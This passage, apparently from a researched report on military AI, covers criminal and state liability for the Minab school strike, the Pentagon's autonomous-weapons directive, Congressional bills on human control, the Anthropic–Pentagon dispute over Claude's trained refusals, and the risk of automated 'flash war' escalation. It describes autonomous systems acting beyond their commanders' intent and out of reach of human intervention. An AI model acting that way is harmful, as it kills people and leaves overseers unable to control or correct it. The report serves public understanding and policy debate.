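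Marta Bo, a legal researcher, makes a bolder argument in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the failures of verification were so obvious that planners could hardly deny either intending an unlawful attack or consciously accepting the risk of one. But officers who never opened a recent photograph may have been grossly careless without being aware of the risk. The evidence about why they chose the building therefore matters. If they had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, as the mission says, somebody was thinking about that particular building and had every reason to look at it. If it was one old entry among a thousand, as officials told the Los Angeles Times, perhaps nobody considered it individually.

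AI could make awareness of risk easier to prove, because tests of the software produce error rates. Suppose a commander approves 2,000 recommendations without any checks, knowing that the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The commander should expect about 20 wrong targets and can be practically certain of at least one, without knowing which targets are wrong. It is unsettled whether this statistical knowledge amounts to recklessness about each strike. The case for recklessness would be much stronger at 10 per cent, the rate that Israeli officers alleged for Lavender.

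### What a commander should have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander had effective control over the subordinates and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. The Rome Statute also requires that a military commander knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". The statute reserves a more lenient test for civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. Just Security describes this test as applying to commanders.

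Even the stricter test is hard to apply to software, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the analyst, the lawyer and the targeting officer were all merely careless, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors would usually do better to examine the commander's own decision to launch the weapon or approve the strike.

Nobody can know everything a complex program will do, but a commander can find out how it performed in tests, under what conditions, and how old its data is. If software labels a timber lorry as a rocket launcher on Monday and the commander hears about it that evening, a mistaken strike on another lorry on Wednesday is foreseeable. Commanders might avoid asking about errors if they are judged only on what they knew, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for what they should have known.

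Armies have given commanders little guidance on how much checking is enough. In The Cove's example, the Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and the ally's software gives a confidence of 0.94. If that figure is accurate, a commander who acts on it knowingly accepts about a 6 per cent chance of error. Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 requires such systems to be lawful, but The Cove says the policy does not define an operational standard.

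The article suggests that the legal officer first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes, and the unit would record the model, its confidence and the checks people made. Those records would help an investigator establish what the commander knew. These are one officer's proposals, not Australian doctrine.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

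Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A review of an artillery shell can remain valid for decades because the shell stays the same. But a software update might raise a program's average accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent while making it worse at recognising schools, and the original review would not show this.

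The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review when changes to a system's algorithms, targets or operating environment make it substantially different from the approved version. Human Rights Watch, in its analysis of the 2023 directive, notes that officials can waive senior review for urgent military need. It quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

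Decision-support software is a harder case, because lawyers disagree about when it counts as a means or method of warfare. The Cove proposes that Australia review such software again when developers update, retrain or replace its model. A full legal review of every small update would be slow, so reviewers could approve a fixed set of tests that include pictures of schools and hospitals, and examine any update whose results fall outside agreed limits.

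An official who approves a weapon in good faith commits no crime if it later fails, but hiding test results that showed it attacking civilians could be criminal. Developers are broadly in the same position, and they are rarely close enough to an attack to have the knowledge a war crime requires. Civil claims against them are also difficult in the United States. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that military contractors are generally not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

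### States can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when their members exceed orders, and owes reparation for their violations of the law. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty. An attack by an autonomous drone is therefore the act of the state that used it, however unpredictable the drone was. This closes much of the legal gap, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

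States often pay without admitting they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting liability. Just Security compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly resulted from an outdated map. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The governments negotiated these payments, and Iran may have no court where it could force a settlement over Minab.

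States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. For Minab, pressure to publish the results comes mainly from Congress. According to The Straits Times, a House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. But this deadline would do little good if officials could keep calling the investigation unfinished.

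### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator, in Elish's account, shields the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. The pilots did make errors, but their training and the design of the cockpit had made those errors more likely.

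An officer with 90 seconds to approve a recommendation could easily end up in the same position, because a signature is much easier to find than a bad threshold in the software. American practice also suggests the opposite danger, that nobody is held responsible. The military punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and it punished nobody aboard the Vincennes. When many people contribute to an error, an institution can blame the most junior of them or decide that no individual was at fault.

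### Who could be liable for Minab?

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the false label that led Maven to recommend the Minab school as a target. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, intelligence officers should check outdated entries against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides satellite imagery. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often develop a different understanding of what such software does.

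Bo wrote in March that these platforms can flag the age of data and that failing to set them up properly would itself violate the duty of precaution. Whatever checks Maven had in February, the staff who expected it to flag stale intelligence should have confirmed that it did before relying on it.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, the most realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The table shows what each participant might answer for, depending on facts the Pentagon has not released.

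| Participant | Possible liability | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who maintained the target database | Dereliction, if in uniform | Whether a particular person had to update the entry |
| Targeting officers | Dereliction; a war crime if they knew it was a school or, on the mission's approach, consciously took the risk | Whether they saw recent images or warnings |
| Legal adviser | Dereliction | Whether the adviser skipped a required check or relied on a false file |
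| Approving commander | Dereliction; a war crime on the same basis as the officers; command responsibility if a subordinate committed a crime | What the commander knew about the age of the data and the quality of the checks |
| Officials who cut the civilian-harm team | Mainly political | Reviews by the team were routine but not mandatory |
| Palantir | Probably none under criminal law; contractual liability to the government is possible | What it promised and whether it hid known defects |
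| United States | Reparation for violating distinction and precautions | Whether its belief about the target was reasonable, on the American view of the law |

Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than in missile defence, because the building was a fixed target and the United States chose both the date of the attack and the number of targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets. An officer who had only minutes for each target could reasonably argue that a thorough check was not feasible. The people who set the schedule could not make that argument, but the officer is much more likely to be charged with dereliction.

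## Who within a country sets the limits on military AI?

Armed forces mostly set their own rules on how much checking a machine needs. In the United States, a Pentagon directive sets the main limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval. In 2026 the president, members of Congress and an AI company all tried to change what the Pentagon may do with AI, and two federal courts ruled on the company's dispute. Because so much of this happened in public, it is easier to trace who sets the limits in the United States than in most other countries.

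### Directive 3000.09 step by step

Officials who want a new weapon must first establish whether the U.S. Department of Defense directive applies to it. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and anything that isn't a weapon system. A program that selects which enemy computers to attack is therefore outside the directive, however autonomous it is.

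The next step is to decide whether the weapon needs a senior review. Autonomous weapons need one by default, but the directive exempts some based on how the military intends to use them. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official rulings.

| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
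| Patriot in automatic mode, guarding a base | Supervised defence of a base or a crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack | No |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed patrol boat | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | No |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | Non-lethal force, without a projectile or blast, against equipment | No |
| Munition that searches a wood for rocket launchers | Autonomous, with no exemption | Yes |
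| The patrol boat's gun, sent to hunt enemy vehicles by itself | A new use outside the exemption | Yes |

The defensive weapons that the directive exempts from senior review may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A crewed aircraft is arguably both. The Patriot missile defense system killed three airmen in 2003 while defending against missiles, a role the directive would now exempt.

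Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The team developing one must document why it qualifies for the exemption, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters operational use. The directive doesn't require an independent official to confirm the claim, although a working group of Pentagon officials gives advice on request. Commanders in the field may not modify an exempt weapon, or use it in a different way, without getting the approval it was exempted from.

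Three officials must all approve a weapon that needs senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. For development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

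The first review covers the design. For the munition that searches an area of ten kilometres by ten for 40 minutes, the officials would have to verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that the munition will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing, and with a jammed radio it could only break off. The officials also check that the design takes account of danger to anything that is not a target, such as a timber lorry, and that there are plans to test the munition against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming. A preliminary legal review must also be complete.

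The second review requires evidence that the plans worked. Tests must have shown how the munition performs in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training on its limitations, a display they can easily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the munition's surroundings or data that could make it fail. Lawyers then complete their review.

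None of these checks has a numerical threshold. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. Two groups of officials could apply the same text to the same munition and reach opposite decisions. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

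### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive doesn't prohibit any category of autonomous weapon. It also doesn't require a person to approve each target, because commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they decide to launch. If the munition passes both reviews, it may search for launchers and destroy them without further human approval, and the same would be true of a weapon designed to attack people.

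Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator has always been "in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and its definition of an autonomous weapon suggests the opposite. The official's description is accurate only if an operator who launches a weapon and has no further role still counts as being in the loop.

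The directive makes three very senior people answerable for each new autonomous weapon, which is more than most countries are known to require. Its weakness is that one department writes the rule, decides which weapons it covers, carries out the reviews and grants the waivers. The quality of the process therefore depends on how seriously the department takes its own guidance.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools about six principles for "responsible AI" that the Pentagon set out in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said the requirements for their projects did not align with the principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects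 after deployment. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. It also didn't test the senior review. But the directive requires weapons to follow the same responsible AI strategy, and three officials couldn't say whether their projects would get the monitoring that reviewers are supposed to verify.

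### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum from October 2024 and gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year.

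The memorandum says little about what the new version should contain. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers. That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone swarm that an operator redirects after it has hit the wrong vehicle would arguably meet that definition. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment" or tell the Pentagon whether to keep the existing standard.

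By early December, three months after the deadline, no updated text had surfaced and no press report had described one. The 2023 version is the latest public one, so outsiders can't tell what has changed, if anything. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did in April with its targeting doctrine.

That Pentagon doctrine, as quoted by Bloomberg, says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A revised directive would be the obvious place for such guidelines.

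Michael Horowitz, whose research on automation bias and human control was discussed earlier, worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he is not very worried about possible changes because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That insistence is a good reason to expect careful testing of drones that might otherwise hit American troops, but it is less reassuring about errors like the one at Minab, where the missiles worked correctly and the database was wrong. Horowitz does want Congress to pass a law establishing the human role in decisions about force.

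### What Congress might add

Congress writes most of its military policy into an annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Many were meant to speed up adoption. Others required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way to assess the models it uses.

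The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write the directive's senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would forbid the military to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

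The committee drew substantial parts of this from a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". They must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

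The bill requires mechanisms for intervening during an attack only "when appropriate given system design", and only as far as practicable. A munition designed to work without a radio link could satisfy those conditions precisely because nobody can intervene. The bill looks stricter than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it mentions intervention, but it also relies on the word "appropriate", which gives the directive most of its flexibility.

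Kelly's testing rules would change more. Before the military could field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify it. Testers would first try to defeat the weapon with jamming, false signals and broken communications, and test it again after any significant software update. This would give a testing official a veto alongside the policy officials who now decide. It is doubtful that the director's office could do this work, since Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

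#### From weapons to decision support

The most important change in these bills may be that they cover software that recommends targets, which the current directive largely ignores. Kelly's bill applies to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which would include Maven. According to NOTUS, the Senate committee's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI "without the incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't define that judgment.

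The House Armed Services Committee's draft takes a different approach to achieve a similar result. It would tell the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The wording covers planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them, which is almost exactly what Maven does, but the draft leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but worries that restrictions will not loosen fast enough as the software improves.

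Kelly's record-keeping rules could supply much of the missing evidence about human supervision. The military would have to keep records of target data, the system's logic and what the operators did, in enough detail for somebody to review an attack afterwards. It would also have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The cases in which nobody fired are errors that reviewers caught, and counting them alongside the errors reviewers missed would show how well supervision works. But Congress would receive the results in classified briefings, so the public might never see them.

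#### Where the bills stand

None of this is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) describes where the bills stood in mid-November. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, an attempt to open debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, and the Senate has not returned to the bill. Committee staff from both chambers are negotiating a compromise that Congress could still pass in December.

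If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress meets. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate language is mainly based on, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. The proposal would probably return in some form, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

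On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. The president can create a command under existing law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the commander needs Senate confirmation, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the planning memo.

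### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes what followed.

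On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to change its contract accordingly, but the company refused to give up its two restrictions. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

The United States attacked Iran the next day, reportedly with Claude's help. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions applied to the use of Claude that affected the most strikes, since a model that ranks targets for officers to approve isn't a fully autonomous weapon. The dispute was about uses that the Pentagon might want in future.

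On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Governments normally worry about such risks when a foreign adversary might hide a flaw in equipment. Hegseth found that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

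#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California set aside the designation under the first law. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

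The second law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. It also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, because the record pointed to a dispute over contract terms.

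Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive manipulation, because it comes at the end of a list of hostile acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

Anthropic has therefore won under one law and lost under the other. The practical result favours the Pentagon, because the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the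 request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

No decision on the request had been reported by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case. This forecast is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

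#### What other suppliers accepted

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, though none has published a complete contract. xAI reportedly accepted the "lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI reached an agreement around the time Anthropic was excluded and published some of the wording. The agreement allows all lawful purposes but says that OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

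OpenAI's condition would rule out very little beyond what the Pentagon already forbids itself, because the main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require human control over each attack. The restriction Anthropic wanted sounds similar, but it would have applied even to weapons that had passed a senior review.

NSPM-11 extends the Pentagon's position to every national security agency. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor, as far as the law permits. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White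 House.

The memorandum doesn't explicitly say suppliers must accept every lawful use. A remote switch that turns a model off would clearly violate it. It is less clear whether a written promise by the Pentagon not to use a model in autonomous weapons would violate it, because the promise doesn't physically stop anyone. Training a model to refuse a task falls in between, and the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" suggests the government would treat it like the switch.

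### Should a supplier be able to restrict lawful use?

Few people dispute that the Pentagon may decline to buy a model that comes with restrictions. They disagree about whether a supplier should insist on restrictions and, if it does, whether the government may bar other companies from using that supplier in their defence work.

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected the managers of Anthropic. If the law allows a weapon and the responsible officials have approved it, a private company that blocks it is overruling them.

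Another argument, which the appeals court's majority accepted, is the practical one that commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work during it, and that built-in restrictions combined with an unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable. Even specialists are unsure where "fully autonomous" begins, as in the case of the scattered tanks. If a contract allowed semi-autonomous weapons but forbade autonomous ones, the supplier's interpretation could matter during a battle, and an army with hundreds of software suppliers could have to deal with an interpretation from each.

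Anthropic's side can answer that "lawful" is a very weak limit here. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the main restriction on them is a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore also agrees to whatever the Pentagon later permits itself. The company that built a model may also know better than the buyer where it fails. A crane manufacturer similarly states a maximum load without usurping the site manager's authority.

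Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon had been using Claude under a contract that contained them. In October, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties filed a brief supporting the company, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that the formal determination came four days after the public announcement and called the reasons for it a pretext. They also warned that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, and that the exclusion could deprive the government of Anthropic's Mythos model and its cybersecurity capabilities. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, which cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the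 world, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

The Pentagon has the better argument about reliability, since it has to know in advance what a model will refuse to do. But that is a stronger reason to buy a different model than to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and that a clean break avoided a slow review of every system that used Claude. Even so, the majority reads the law so broadly that, as the National Law Review notes, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could now count as a supply-chain risk.

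Anthropic's argument that the law is weak is also sound, but it supports changing the law more than relying on suppliers. A contract restricts only one company's product. Once Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon could turn to other models, and even if Anthropic won completely in court, another supplier's model could still guide an autonomous weapon. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not stop the work either. A company's refusal can delay a use of AI or draw attention to it, as Anthropic's did in the Senate, but only a rule that binds the Pentagon would apply to every model it buys.

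### Published rules in other countries

Other governments publish much less about how they approve military AI. Some have issued principles for what a system should be like without saying who must approve it or what evidence the approver needs.

Britain comes closest to the American arrangement. Its 2022 policy on human involvement applies alongside JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive. JSP 936 covers AI throughout the armed forces, including decision-support software, and requires project teams to assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to more senior officials. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 but less specific about autonomous weapons.

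NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The alliance has few forces of its own, so each member applies the principles through its national rules. They apply more directly to systems that NATO owns, such as the version of Maven it bought for its headquarters in 2025.

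The table compares the public rules. The entries for China, Russia and Israel are the least certain, because outsiders may have missed a document due to its location or language.

| Country or alliance | Public rules | Named officials who must approve an autonomous weapon? | Do the rules cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023); any 2026 update is not public | Yes | Largely not; bills in Congress would change this |
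| United Kingdom | Policy of 2022 and JSP 936 (2024) | Risks go to senior officials, but there is no separate review for autonomous weapons | Yes |
| NATO | Six principles (2021) | No; left to members | Yes, in general terms |
| China | Position papers for international talks; no domestic approval procedure appears to be public | None known | Unknown |
| Russia | The defence ministry says it adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022; the full text does not appear to be public | None known | Unknown |
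| Israel | Public statements about targeting software; the underlying rules do not appear to be public | None known | The army says that analysts must examine each target independently |

Unpublished rules may be just as strict as published ones, but outsiders can't check whether anyone follows them. Israeli or Chinese officers may work under detailed orders that nobody outside has seen. Anyone can compare the Pentagon official's claim about a human in the loop with the published directive and see that they don't match. In the dispute over Lavender, nobody outside can tell whether a 20-second check would break the Israeli army's rules.

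## How does delegation to machines affect escalation between states?

When a country keeps its rules on military AI secret, its rivals don't know them either. If one of its drones fires on a foreign ship in disputed waters, the ship's government may be unable to tell whether an officer ordered the attack, the software followed an earlier instruction, or the system malfunctioned. That government still has to choose a response, and its own automated systems may respond before it does.

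Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is accidental if it starts with something unplanned, such as a malfunction, and inadvertent if it follows from deliberate acts whose effects nobody intended. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, gives Germany's march through Belgium in 1914 as an example of inadvertent escalation. Germany planned the march but did not expect Britain to declare war over it. Automated weapons can cause both kinds. Escalation would be accidental if a drone mistook a trawler for a warship, and inadvertent if the drone correctly applied a rule in a situation its commander never imagined.

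### Less time to consult

Suppose a frigate is patrolling disputed waters when its radar detects a rival's surveillance drone 30 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at 180 kilometres an hour. The drone's navigation has failed, but nobody on the frigate knows this. One of the rival's destroyers is 20 kilometres from the frigate. The times in the table are invented. In the right-hand column, both navies have set their software to shoot down any aircraft that comes within three kilometres and to fire back at any ship that attacks their forces.

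| Time after detection | People control the response | Machines control the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 minutes | The frigate's crew radios warnings, and the captain consults fleet headquarters | Software tracks the drone; the captain may consult headquarters and override it |
| 9 minutes | The captain orders the crew to shoot down the drone | Software shoots down the drone |
| 9 minutes 5 seconds | The destroyer's crew starts to report the launch | The destroyer fires at the frigate |
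| 9 minutes 10 seconds | The destroyer's captain asks for orders | The frigate fires at the destroyer |
| 10 minutes 12 seconds | The destroyer's captain is still waiting | The first missile reaches the frigate |
| 1 hour | Both governments decide to send protests | Both governments learn that they have been in a battle |

Delegation makes little difference before the first shot, because either captain has nine minutes to ask for instructions. Afterwards, the destroyer's government has almost an hour to decide how to answer the loss of a drone if people control the response, and five seconds if machines do. Five seconds is too short to consult a minister, though operators could still intervene in theory. The Aegis system on American warships, for example, has an "auto-special" mode in which it launches missiles by itself unless operators abort, according to *Army of None*, the Arms Control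 Association's review of a book by Paul Scharre.

Human control doesn't guarantee the extra hour either. Captains can often return fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and they may have good reason to hurry, since they could lose the ship while waiting for orders. Shugart notes that the side that first attacks effectively usually wins in naval missile combat, and that a smaller navy could become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo.

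People are better than machines at following vague orders. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre give the example "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A crew can work out what its government would want when a drone behaves oddly, but someone must specify software's response beforehand. Language models can interpret such an order better than the systems of 2021 could, but a navy probably could not test their judgement well enough to rely on it in a crisis.

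Delegation can also make fighting harder to stop. A drone that operates without a radio link can't receive news of a ceasefire, so it might attack after the war is over. Slow communications caused the same problem in January 1815, when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe.

### Could there be a flash war?

Each navy's rule in the right-hand column of the table looks reasonable by itself, but together the rules lead to a battle because each machine's shot triggers the other's. Scharre compares this possibility to a stock-market crash. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which machines interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation.

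On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. A large automated sell order had entered a volatile market, and high-speed trading programs began reacting to one another's trades. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, mostly by passing the same ones back and forth. The exchange's software then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and the price stopped falling.

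Even very simple programs can escalate against each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Neither program malfunctioned, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a navy can test its own software thoroughly but cannot test it against a rival's secret software.

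The comparison with markets is limited because trades take milliseconds, while ships take hours to arrive and missiles take minutes, which gives people chances to intervene. A flash war is most plausible where armed machines are already close together, as in the naval example, or on computer networks. The political scientist Jon Lindsay is more sceptical, joking in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that war "at machine speed" is ten years away and always will be. In the Iran campaign of 2026, software prepared target lists in minutes, which weakens his point, but people still approved the strikes and no Iranian system was responding to them automatically. There is no known case of two states' automated weapons escalating a conflict by reacting to each other.

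War is worse than the market in one respect, because acts such as sinking a frigate can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades made during the flash crash of May 2010.

### Accidents that look like orders

A government can also mistake an accident for an attack and go to war slowly, with people making every later decision. In August 1964 the crew of an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats. Bad weather and false radar returns had misled them, and the attack appears never to have happened, but the report helped bring the United States openly into the Vietnam War. Shugart calls the incident perhaps the best example of a somewhat inadvertent escalation, but notes that the defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress about it.

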